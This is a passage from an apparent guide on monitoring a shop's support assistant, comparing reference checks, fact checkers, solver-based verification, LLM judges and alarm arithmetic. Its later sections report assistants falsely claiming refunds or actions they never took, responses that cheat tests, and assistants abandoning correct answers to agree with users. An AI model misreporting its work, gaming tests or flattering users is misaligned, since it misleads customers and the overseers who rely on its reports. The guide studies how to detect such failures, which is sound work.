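| Live database | The purchase date in the order record | Immediately | Someone has to keep it current |
| Rule or calculation | The purchase date plus 30 days | Immediately | It covers only what the rule mentions |
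| Test that software can run | Trying a discount code at the checkout | Within seconds | Few answers can be run |
| Expert's answer | The returns manager's verdict | After hours or days | It takes staff time |
| Later outcome | The warehouse accepts or refuses the kettle | After weeks | Many answers have no outcome |
| Fixed question with an approved answer | "How long do I have to return a kettle?", sent every hour | Immediately | It doesn't test customers' own questions |

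Automated tests work well for models that write code. *LLM Monitoring*, a guide from Comet, which sells monitoring tools, gives the example of a model that writes database queries. The team can run each query on a database with known contents and check whether it returns the right records.

Rules raise few false alarms, but they catch only the errors they cover. *FinVerBench* (2026) used a program to check company accounts against 15 accounting relationships, such as assets equalling liabilities plus equity. The program raised no false alarms, partly because the researchers' error-free accounts satisfied all 15 relationships by construction. It caught 52.8% of the errors that the researchers had inserted, including every error that broke a link between two financial statements, but only 31% of arithmetic errors and 14% of errors in year-on-year figures. The shop's date calculation has the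 same limitation, because it would pass an answer that gives the right deadline but leaves out the condition about the original box.

### Checking that files and people exist

Slackbot, the assistant in the workplace messaging service Slack, answers questions using a company's messages and files, but it sometimes names things that don't exist. Slack says its software can detect invented people and channels, as well as links to files and messages that aren't in the customer's workspace. It replaces them with a tag such as "User not found" or "Link not found". The rest of the answer stays on the screen, and Slack tells users to review all of it carefully.

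This check needs no language model, because it only looks up whether a name is in the database. The shop could check order numbers, product names and store addresses the same way. But an answer can name real things and still be false. If Slackbot wrote that Maria approved the budget in the finance channel, the answer would pass as long as Maria and the channel existed, even if she had rejected the budget.

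### Matching an answer to a reference

A monitor that has a reference must still check whether the answer agrees with it. Suppose the approved answer is "You can return items within 30 days." The table compares three simple methods for checking other answers against it. The number comparison converts words such as "thirty" to digits and accepts an answer if any number in it is 30. Word overlap is twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in both texts.

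| Assistant's answer | Correct? | Exact match | Number comparison | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You can return items within 30 days." | Yes | Accepts | Accepts | 100% |
| "You have thirty days to send it back." | Yes | Rejects | Accepts | 27% |
| "You can return items within 90 days." | No | Rejects | Rejects | 86% |
| "You have 90 days, or 30 for sale items." | No | Rejects | Accepts | 50% |

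Word overlap ranks both wrong answers above a correct one, so no threshold could separate the correct answer from the wrong ones. Exact match accepts no wrong answers, but it rejects most correct ones if the model writes freely. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), five models answered medical questions with an accuracy of 18% to 66%, but for 80% of the expected answers, none of them reproduced the reference word for word.

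A checker can reject a correct answer because it is written differently from the reference. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a rule-based checker that rejected 0.028672 because the reference was 448/15625, the same number written as a fraction. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) found that two of three such checkers rejected a correct pair of lists because the model gave the lists in the opposite order. Dates cause similar trouble, since 03/04 means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States.

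Loosening the comparison can make a checker accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use when training models. One checker accepted any whole number that was off by one if the reference was 10,000 or more. That might be harmless for a population figure, but the checker would also accept order number 10,483 when the correct one was 10,482.

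In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer in mathematics, but they rejected 7% to 14% of correct ones. On general science questions, where wording varies more, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. Even a 7% rate would mean about 6,900 false alarms a day at the shop.

A language model can recognise that "thirty days to send it back" means the same as the approved answer, but it can also accept wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* compared a rule-based checker with a language model on 500 mathematics answers. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while the language model wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168.

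Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, had much better results with recent models that received the reference answer. They measured the models' agreement with a rule-based checker on hard mathematics problems, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference answer. DeepSeek V3, which is about 400 times larger, scored 0.98 with it but only 0.72 without it. On two sets of questions from other subjects, models with the reference answer agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. A shop with a limited budget therefore has good reason to spend money on approved answers before paying for a larger model to grade without them.

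Comparing an answer with a single reference works poorly when a question has many right answers. If a customer asks for a kettle under £40 with a two-year guarantee, comparing the assistant's suggestion with one approved kettle would reject others that meet the request. It would be easier to look up the suggested kettle's price and guarantee in the catalogue.

People can disagree about whether two answers match. "You have a month to return it" is close to 30 days, but a month can have 28 or 31 days. *AutoVerifier* (2026) argues that such verdicts depend on unstated assumptions, such as how much rounding to allow. Its checker records its recurring errors and turns them into written rules that people can edit. It averaged 93% accuracy on four tests, higher than the other checkers in the comparison.

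Splunk, which sells monitoring software, offers model-based matching as a ready-made metric. Splunk's *Ground Truth Adherence* describes how the software asks GPT-4o several times whether the answer and the expected response are equivalent, then returns true or false with one explanation that agrees with the majority of GPT-4o's judgements. The metric works only in experiments with a prepared set of expected responses, so the shop couldn't apply it to customers' questions as they arrive.

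Splunk reports F1 scores of 0.90 to 0.94 on its own data, but these are hard to interpret. They are for four models other than GPT-4o, and they measure how well the metric identifies answers that match, whereas the shop would mainly want to find those that don't. If 85% of the test answers matched, a program that always returned "true" would have an F1 score of about 0.92.

### Fixed questions in a live system

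The shop can check the live assistant against approved answers if it asks the questions itself. Comet recommends regularly sending standard prompts to any model that its supplier may update without notice. The questions should go through the same search, instructions and model as a customer's question, because any of these could have changed. The shop should send them from a test account so that the assistant doesn't issue a real refund.

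Suppose the shop sends 200 questions every hour, which adds 4,800 answers to its daily 100,000. If the assistant normally gets 1% wrong, each run will contain about two errors. An update that raised the error rate to 5% would produce about ten, which staff would notice within the hour. A rise from 1% to 1.5% would add only one error per run, and staff couldn't tell that from chance without combining many runs.

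Outsiders can use the method too. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put news questions with known answers to six commercial chatbots. In one part of the study, the chatbots answered the 150 questions from a single day in their own words. The grading rules accepted paraphrases and close rounding, such as "roughly $50,000" for exactly $50,000, and all three graders agreed on 805 of 850 answers. The rules counted "I could not find" as wrong. The shop might prefer to count such replies separately, because a customer who gets no answer can still ask staff, while one who gets a false answer may act on it.

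Fixed questions can't show which customers received wrong answers. They also miss any subject that nobody thought to include. If the shop starts selling furniture and doesn't add questions about it, the assistant could get every furniture question wrong without affecting the results.

### Checking claims against Wikipedia and the web

Many answers contain general facts that aren't in the company's own records, such as whether an aluminium kettle will work on an induction hob. Researchers have built checkers that split such answers into claims, as some groundedness checkers do, and look for evidence in an encyclopaedia or on the web.

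In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) checked model-written biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT averaged 58%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, averaged 72%. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so the researchers built an automatic checker that estimated a model's overall score to within two percentage points of the human figure. Many of the checker's individual verdicts could still be wrong, because errors can cancel out in an average.

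Min and colleagues stated three assumptions: nobody could dispute whether Wikipedia supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and Wikipedia doesn't contradict itself. The second would cause the most trouble at the shop. An answer with three correct details and a false promise of 90 days would score 75%, even though the promise is what matters to the customer. The score also leaves out questions that the model declines to answer. ChatGPT declined 14% of the questions, which probably raised its score.

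SAFE, from 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, discards irrelevant claims, and by default runs five searches for each remaining claim before reaching a verdict. Zhao, Liu and colleagues compared the two methods with their own, BAFE, in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025). BAFE tries Wikipedia first and runs one web search if Wikipedia doesn't support the claim. Three people with full internet access judged 786 facts from biographies, and their majority verdict was the ground truth.

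| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per response | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

FActScore did worst mainly because it checked each biography against a single page. For example, it marked a true statement about who directed *The Devil's Advocate* as unsupported because the fact was on the film's page, not the actor's. At BAFE's price, checking 100,000 answers of this length would cost about $6,700 a day. The shop's answers are shorter, but a seven-minute check would still finish long after the customer had read the reply.

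*VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) speeds up an earlier method, VeriScore, which made about 60 calls to models and search engines for a typical response and took about 100 seconds. VeriFastScore runs a search for each sentence, then uses one small model to extract and judge all the claims together, which cuts the time to about 15 seconds. Its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's. This measures how closely it matches the slower method, including that method's mistakes.

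*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a newer comparison, reports much less favourable results for SAFE, VeriScore and VeriFastScore. It tested them on sentences from long answers, including scientific ones, and measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, SAFE scored 53.5%, and VeriFastScore, which uses its own model, scored 58.4%. VeriScore scored 64.5% but gave a verdict on only 74% of the sentences. The paper's own method, also called ElementCheck, scored 64.8% and gave a verdict on 81%.

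SAFE's 53.5% and its 84% agreement with people are compatible, because agreement can be high when most claims are true. In Wang and colleagues' largest dataset, about 80% of the sentences were supported, so a checker that approved everything would have been right about 80% of the time. One stripped-down version of ElementCheck was right 79% of the time but flagged only 16% of the unsupported sentences. Adding a second, narrower search for the unresolved parts of a sentence raised that share to 52%, but also raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 11%. Giving the first check twice as many search results instead lowered the share of unsupported sentences it flagged to 11%.

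Wang and colleagues rank the methods by multiplying balanced accuracy by coverage. This penalises methods that skip difficult sentences, but it also rewards guessing. SAFE scores 51.6 on this measure, almost the same as ElementCheck's 52.4, because it gives a verdict on nearly every sentence, though its verdicts are little better than chance.

None of these checkers would be much use for the returns policy. A web search might find the shop's old page or another retailer's rules, and either could appear to support the wrong answer.

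### Translating a policy into logic

A returns policy consists of rules, and software can reason exactly about rules once someone has written them in a formal language. AWS sells this as Automated Reasoning checks, part of the same Bedrock Guardrails product as its groundedness filter. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, most of whom are at AWS, explains how the checks work.

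A language model translates a company's policy into variables and logical rules, which staff can inspect and correct. A shop's rule might be that a customer can return a small appliance if she bought it no more than 30 days ago and has the original box, and otherwise can't. When the assistant answers a question, three language models each translate the exchange into facts and a conclusion. By default, the service reports the translation as ambiguous unless all three agree.

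A program called a solver then tests the conclusion. It searches for a situation in which the rules and facts hold but the conclusion is false. If none exists, the conclusion is valid. The solver also searches for a situation in which the rules and facts hold and the conclusion is true. If none exists, the conclusion is invalid. If both situations exist, the result is "satisfiable", meaning that the conclusion might be true but doesn't follow from the rules and facts given.

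| Facts in the conversation | Assistant's conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle, bought 20 days ago, original box | She can return it | Valid |
| Kettle, bought 45 days ago, original box | She can return it | Invalid |
| Kettle, bought 20 days ago, box not mentioned | She can return it | Satisfiable |

The last result reveals the forgotten condition, which a groundedness checker can miss. The solver can also show which detail is missing by producing one case with the box and one without it.

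An and colleagues give a harder example. A park charges $37.50 in the low season, offers a discount to visitors over 65 and sells credits that they can use towards the fee. An older visitor has $35.40, and a chatbot tells him this isn't enough. Without credits, he would pay $35.75 including tax. If he uses credits, his discount falls from 40% to 25%, but he can buy $15 of credit for $9, which brings the total to about $35.34. The solver found this combination. Two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, wrongly judged the chatbot's answer correct.

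### What the 99% claim measures

AWS claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" when it launched the service (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). It repeated the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). In An and colleagues' main test, however, the service's accuracy was 42.4%.

In the same test, the service approved 10 wrong answers in 1,689 decisions. An and colleagues report this as a soundness of 99.4%, which they define as one minus the number of wrong answers approved divided by the number of all answers checked. This measure does not penalise a program for failing to approve correct answers, so a program that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%. The service failed to approve 962 of the 1,131 correct answers.

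Recall and the false alarm rate show the trade-off more clearly. These figures, calculated from An and colleagues' results, count every answer that a method did not approve as flagged:

| Method | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 98% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three verdicts that must agree | 95% | 68% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 79% | 14% |
| MiniCheck | 65% | 16% |

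At the shop, an 85% false alarm rate would flag about 84,000 good answers each day. An and colleagues defend the trade-off for regulated industries, where approving a false promise may be far worse than sending a correct answer to staff. The assistant can also rewrite a rejected answer using the solver's explanation. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The same service judged the rewritten answers, so the increase doesn't establish how many were correct.

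Correcting the rules can make the checks more accurate. An and colleagues spent several hours correcting the translation of Ryanair's refund policy. In a test of 62 cases, wrong approvals fell from two to zero, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45%. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) also says that results depend on how well the customer defines the policy. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

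All these performance figures come from the vendor. The test data is not public, and the researchers made many of its wrong answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition. They acknowledge that real models may make different errors.

Research from outside AWS is relevant to the method, though it doesn't measure the accuracy of AWS's service. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes translations that won't run from those that run but mean something else. The second kind is more dangerous because nothing visibly fails. In an example from *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), reversing a "greater than" sign changes the meaning of a rule, yet the solver returns the same verdict. The solver proves what follows from the rules it receives, but can't check whether they match the original text. If the shop translated its outdated help page, the solver would correctly prove from it that customers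 have 60 days.

### When the reference is wrong, disputed or out of date

Reference answers are sometimes wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used programming test, were incorrect. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a test in which three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference. The reference had used a scale factor that the written requirements did not define. Such agreement between models is a good reason to inspect the reference, but it doesn't prove the reference wrong, because models can share an error.

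Such errors can last indefinitely if a company tests a reference only against the system that produced it. If the shop saved the assistant's old replies as approved answers, for example, the assistant would appear accurate whenever it repeated an old mistake.

Some policies are ambiguous. Ryanair wrote that passengers might get a refund if their departure was at least five hours late, but An and colleagues couldn't tell whether this applied to people who had taken the flight anyway. Two careful experts could give different answers, and building a monitor to treat either one as correct would hide the disagreement. The airline would have to decide what the policy means before anyone could measure the assistant's accuracy on that question.

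References also need dates. Suppose the shop cuts its returns window from 60 days to 30 on 1 June, but only for new purchases. A customer who bought a kettle on 20 May still has 60 days, so a monitor using a database that stores only the current limit would flag a correct answer. The database has to include the date from which each limit applies, and the monitor needs the purchase date.

### Late and selective labels

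Because some labels arrive weeks after the answer, last week's answers will tend to look better than last month's, even if the assistant hasn't changed. The shop can compare weeks more fairly by counting only the errors it discovers within a fixed period after each answer, such as 30 days. But it must then wait for that period to pass, which delays the warning.

Labels that never arrive cause a more serious problem, because the answers that have labels may differ from the rest. Slack lets users report a bad response with a thumbs-down button, where their company allows it. Suppose the shop adds one, and customers press it after 5% of wrong answers and 1% of good ones. Each day they would report 50 of the 1,000 wrong answers and 990 of the 99,000 good ones, or 1.04% of all answers. This is close to the true 1% error rate only by coincidence. If wrong answers doubled to 2,000 a day, the reported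 share would rise only to 1.08%.

Warehouse records are biased in a different way. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that she has 90 days to return her kettle, she may send it back on day 60, and the warehouse will refuse it. If it wrongly tells her that she is too late, she will probably keep the kettle, and the mistake won't appear in the records. Staff who relied on these records would see the assistant's generous errors but not its strict ones. They might respond by making the assistant stricter, which would create more of the errors they can't see.

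Blocking answers also removes labels. The monitor in the first section flagged 800 of the shop's 1,000 wrong answers. If it blocked every flagged answer, customers would receive 97,220 answers, of which 200 were wrong. Even perfect records of what happened next would give an error rate of 0.2%, which is correct for the answers customers saw. The assistant's own error rate would still be 1%, so the shop would underestimate the risk of switching the monitor off if it relied on the 0.2% figure.

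More thumbs-down reports or warehouse records would not remove these biases. The shop needs staff to check a random sample of answers, including blocked ones, whether or not anyone complained. Even a small random sample can help correct an estimate based on the other labels.

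## When should another language model judge the answer?

A database can confirm a return deadline, but it can't show whether the assistant answered the customer's question or left out something she needed to know. An LLM judge can attempt both, because it grades an answer by following written instructions.

### Writing the instructions

The guide *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* describes three designs. A judge can score one answer by itself, choose the better of two answers, or compare an answer with an approved one. Choosing between two tends to be more reliable for subjective qualities such as persuasiveness. A live assistant usually produces only one answer per question, however, so the shop needs a judge that can grade a single answer. Its instructions might read:

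> You check answers from a shop's support assistant. You will receive the returns policy, the customer's order record, the conversation and the assistant's latest answer. Fail the answer if it (1) gives a deadline, price or condition that conflicts with the policy or the order record, (2) claims a refund or exchange that the order record does not show, or (3) leaves out a condition that affects this customer. Ignore length, politeness and confidence. Quote the words in the answer, and the line in the policy or record, that determine the verdict. Then write PASS, FAIL or UNCLEAR.

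The judge can apply the second rule only if the shop's software gives it the order record. The quotations come before the verdict so that the verdict can draw on them, since a language model bases each word on the text so far. Staff review the answers marked UNCLEAR.

These instructions show why judges are attractive. Staff can add a rule without collecting training examples, as they can with a safety classifier that reads a written policy. The judge can also use the whole conversation. For example, "Yes, you can still return it" is wrong if the customer said three messages earlier that she bought the kettle 40 days ago. When the judge fails an answer, staff can check the policy lines it quoted instead of searching the whole policy.

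### Verdicts, scales and wording

The shop could ask for a score from 1 to 5 instead of a verdict. It would then have to decide what separates a 3 from a 4 and which scores should raise an alarm. The guide's author prefers yes-or-no verdicts because they make it easy to calculate recall and the false alarm rate.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested how much a judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions. One pair of instructions was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." It also repeated each instruction unchanged to separate the effect of wording from random variation. Across 25 judges, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the effect was large enough to matter in practice by the paper's own standard.

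Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 was the least stable task. It remained so when the researchers reduced the scores to two values, so the vagueness of "coherence" may contribute as much as the scale. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a much smaller test, found that rewording an instruction changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. The shop should therefore retest the judge after any edit to its instructions.

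### Checking a judge against people

To test the judge, the shop needs answers that staff have graded. A random sample would contain too few wrong answers, so staff might collect 200 known errors and 800 good answers. If the judge flags 160 of the errors and 24 of the good answers, its recall is 80% and its false alarm rate is 3%. The recall figure covers only the kinds of error that staff found.

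The judge agrees with staff on 936 of the 1,000 answers, or 93.6%. That sounds impressive, but a judge that passed everything would agree on 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Staff failed 20% of the answers and the judge failed 18.4%. Two graders with those rates would agree by chance on 0.2 × 0.184 + 0.8 × 0.816, or 69%, of the answers. Staff and the judge agreed on 93.6%, so kappa is (0.936 − 0.69)/(1 − 0.69), or 0.79. A judge that passed every answer would have a kappa of 0.

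*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with human labels. On MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with expert preferences, 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.48. The gap between the two figures probably exaggerates the effect of chance, because the 85% leaves out pairs that people called a tie. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

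A judge's results on one test don't reliably predict its results on another. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar kappas on MT-Bench, 0.47 and 0.49. On JudgeBench, where the labels depend on objective correctness, their kappas were 0.28 and 0.88.

A judge model can give consistent verdicts and still favour an answer because of its position. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B nearly always repeated its verdicts, yet chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though they showed it every pair in both orders.

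Taking a majority vote of the same judge's answers adds little if it repeats its mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that a small Qwen judge's accuracy on deliberately misleading comparisons rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Mixing different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

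### Length, confidence and family

Some judges give higher scores to longer answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges favoured expanded answers, Claude favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. Yang, Hou and Yang added harmless filler to answers and found that their measure of bias was 0.55 for the smallest Qwen judge and about 0.13 for larger MiniMax models. But Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges.

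The studies measured different things. A correlation across ordinary pairs of answers doesn't separate the effect of length from that of quality, whereas adding filler changes little besides length. Norman and colleagues also used only one set of grading instructions. The shop could run its own test by adding a paragraph of pleasantries to 100 answers and counting how many verdicts change.

Confidence is a greater danger for a support assistant, because "You have 90 days" sounds more authoritative than "I think it's 30 days, but please check." *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had seven models score job interview answers, and all seven scored confident answers higher than hedged ones, by 0.41 to 1.30 points. The paired answers sometimes differed in substance as well as in confidence, so not all of the gap is bias. Most of the models were small, and all are now old.

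A judge may also favour answers from its own model or from related ones. This is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for answer quality and still found that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, and that GPT and Claude judges tended to overrate answers from related models. However, Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, and *UDA* (2025) found biases ranging from −38% to +90% on one set of questions.

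Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer does little to reduce the judge's bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a test on medical questions, hiding the name removed only about 8% of the bias. The judges seem to favour a familiar writing style whether or not the model is named. If the shop uses the same model as assistant and judge, it risks missing errors that a judge from another model family would catch. The shop can find out which judge is better only by comparing them on answers graded by staff.

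### When the supplier updates the judge

A judge that passed every test may grade differently after its supplier replaces the model. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had successive versions of several models review the same scientific papers. The share of papers the judge would accept fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5, and by 53 between two Gemini models. The two Opus versions still differed by 79 points when both were told to accept about 30% of papers.

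The two Opus versions agreed much better on which papers were best, with a correlation of 0.73 between their rankings of 57 papers. Part of the change came from Opus 5.5 listing more weaknesses, a median of 27 per paper compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. A third model judged that the papers' text supported most of the weaknesses on both lists. A company that fails an answer for any weakness could therefore see its failure rate jump without the assistant getting worse.

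Newer judges aren't always stricter. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in essay scoring. All five changed how severely the judge graded, but not in a consistent direction. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that one Qwen update made the judge more lenient. They distinguish three kinds of change, illustrated here with three answers that the old version scored 5, 4 and 3:

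| Change | New scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| All scores shift | 4, 3, 2 | Adjust the threshold |
| The order changes | 3, 5, 4 | Grade the answers again, or keep the old version |
| The scores bunch together | 4, 4, 4 | Reject the new version |

After an update, a Mistral model gave 93% of research proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one. Staff who read only the comments would not have noticed that the scores had become useless.

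Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new version with about 200 calls before using it. This can identify the kind of change but may underestimate its size. When they replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the two versions put 12.5% of the test examples on different sides of the threshold, compared with 33% in a larger set. The shop can keep its 1,000 graded answers and run them all through each new version.

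### Detecting false claims of success

Some assistants can issue refunds and change orders as well as answer questions, and they may report an action they haven't taken. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this a "false success" and compares LLM judges with a small classifier for detecting it.

Most of the data came from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. At the end of each run, a program checks whether the database is in the correct state. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight model families and sorted the 1,730 failures by the assistant's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" marked a claim of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" marked an honest failure. This method labelled 616 runs as false successes, about 6% of all runs. A manual check of 200 labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

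The main classifier used only the assistant's last message. It represented the message by its words and two-word phrases using TF-IDF, a method that gives more weight to phrases that are rare across all messages. In the standard version, a phrase found in one message in 100 gets about 5.6 times the weight of one found in every message. The classifier combined 300 small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Its training data included false successes and real successes but excluded honest failures.

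Five judge models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the whole run, with the assistant's database requests and their results, and said whether the assistant had completed the task. Advani also tried a checklist, step-by-step instructions, and versions of the run without some or all of the assistant's own words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best result, an AUROC of 0.64, when the last message was left out. Giving it the benchmark's list of correct actions produced 0.63, so a lack of information doesn't explain the poor result.

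The paper's most striking comparison is at the point where each monitor flags 10% of the runs. The last two rows here are calculated from its recall and precision figures:

| | Classifier | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 72% | 13% |
| Precision | 50% | 58% |
| False successes in the test set | About 7% | About 45% |
| Highest possible recall | 100% | About 22% |

The classifier found 72% of the false successes and the judge 13%, but they were tested on different sets of runs. Nearly half of the runs the judge checked were false successes, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the runs would have found only about 22% of the false successes. The judge still did poorly, since flagging 10% of the runs at random would have found 10%. AUROC is a fairer measure of the gap, at 0.83 for the classifier on new tasks and 0.64 for the judge.

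The 72% probably overstates the classifier's performance too. The classifier achieved an AUROC of 0.94 when runs of the same task could appear in both the training and test data, and 0.83 on new tasks. Its results at three flag rates imply an AUROC of about 0.91, which is closer to the first figure. Even so, half of its flags were false alarms.

Another concern is that Advani selected the false successes by their wording, which could have helped a classifier that reads wording. Removing the 30 phrases most useful to the classifier barely changed the result, but that check used the easier test, in which the classifier could also have learned which tasks assistants often fail.

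Advani repeated the comparison on AppWorld, where coding assistants use simulated email, shopping and payment apps. The labels there came from a status field in a database, not from wording. The classifier, which read the sequence of requests to the apps, had an AUROC of 0.95, and the best judge had 0.54. This comparison is weak evidence about the judges, because every run in the judges' sample had failed. Advani asked them whether the assistant had completed its task, so a judge that correctly answered "no" every time, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5.

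There is better evidence that confident claims mislead judges. On tau2-bench, hiding the last message from the judges improved four of the five, though some only slightly. The judges also rated failure as more likely when the assistant admitted it than when it falsely claimed success, which is understandable.

The tree-based classifier transferred well to new model families, with an average AUROC of 0.91, but poorly to new subjects. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on shop runs, or the reverse, its AUROC averaged 0.67. A simpler linear classifier started at 0.69 and reached 0.83 after training on 100 examples of each kind from the new subject. With the same examples, the tree-based classifier fell to 0.54. The shop would therefore do better to start with the linear classifier and train it on the shop's own data. For a claim such as "I've sent your refund," it would do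 better still to look up the refund in its payment records.

### Misses and false alarms in 22 judges

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of misbehaviour, using 1,505 pairs of good and bad responses to the same or closely matched tasks. The bad responses included insecure code, attempts to cheat a test, and cases in which a model abandoned a correct answer because of a user's mistaken suggestion, like a shop assistant agreeing with a customer who insists that she has 90 days.

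Among the 22 models they tested as judges, the share of bad responses missed ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Judges that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. The researchers also tested the effect of making judges quote evidence when they found misbehaviour:

| Judge | Recall, verdict only | False alarm rate, verdict only | Recall, with quotations | False alarm rate, with quotations |
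|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 32% | 75% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 41% | 87% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 36% | 93% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70% | 39% | 80% | 36% |

For three of the four judges, asking for quotations raised recall but also caused many more false alarms. Only the fourth, Qwen3-14B, improved on both measures. The false alarms may occur because a judge told to find evidence quotes something harmless. This is a reason to test the shop's instructions with and without the quotation rule.

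At the shop, a 36% false alarm rate would mean about 35,600 good answers flagged each day. The shop's rate may be lower because its instructions name three specific faults, whereas the benchmark's instructions used the term "misbehavior" without defining it. The overall rates also combine very different results for different kinds of error. With verdicts only, DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of safety violations but flagged 47% of the harmless responses paired with them. In cases involving a user's mistaken suggestion, it missed 33% of the bad responses and flagged 21% of the good ones.

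Yang, Hu and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to detect misbehaviour. After training on insecure code, it missed almost none of the insecure code in the test, down from 59% before, with a false alarm rate of only 3%. But it missed 86% of the programs that cheated a test. After training on all 153,581 examples, the model still missed 70% of the cheating programs, compared with 49% before any training.

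### Choosing between a judge and a small classifier

A small classifier is better than a judge for an error that recurs in a recognisable form, if the shop has labelled examples of it. If the assistant often says it has issued refunds when it hasn't, and the shop can't check this automatically, a few hundred labelled conversations may be enough to train a useful classifier. The classifier can also run in about a millisecond, whereas a judge took about four seconds in Advani's test.

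Collecting those examples can be the main obstacle. If 1% of answers are wrong, staff would have to read about 10,000 random answers to find 100 errors, and those errors might be of several kinds. A judge can be used without those examples, but staff still need to label answers to validate it, so it saves less human work than you might expect from its short instructions.

A judge is a better choice than a classifier when the rule is new, the error takes many forms, or the verdict depends on a document or an earlier message. For example, if a classifier had learned that "90 days" is usually wrong and the shop then extended its returns window to 90 days, the classifier would flag correct answers until staff retrained it, while a judge would need only the new policy.

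Advani combined the classifier's score with the judge's, giving the classifier three-quarters of the weight, and the AUROC rose from 0.834 to 0.855. A gain that small would rarely justify running a judge on every answer, but the judge's written reasons could help staff review the answers the classifier flags.

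## How do scores become alarms and error rates?

The shop uses a monitor's scores to decide which answers to block or review and to estimate how often the assistant is wrong. Both uses depend on the mix of good and bad answers in live traffic, which is usually very different from the mix in a test set.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the shop has a monitor with a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, which is better than any detector did on the natural errors in TRIVIA+. Of the day's 100,000 answers, 1,000 are wrong, and the monitor flags 900 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 good answers, or 4,950. Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged answers are wrong, a precision of about 15%, so staff find one error in every six or seven flagged answers they read.

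If the false alarm rate were 1%, the monitor would flag only 990 good answers, and precision would rise to 900/1,890, or 48%. Improving recall helps far less. A monitor that caught all 1,000 errors but still had a false alarm rate of 5% would have a precision of 17%.

The calculation is simpler with odds, meaning the number of bad answers for each good one:

odds that a flagged answer is bad = odds that any answer is bad × (recall / false alarm rate)

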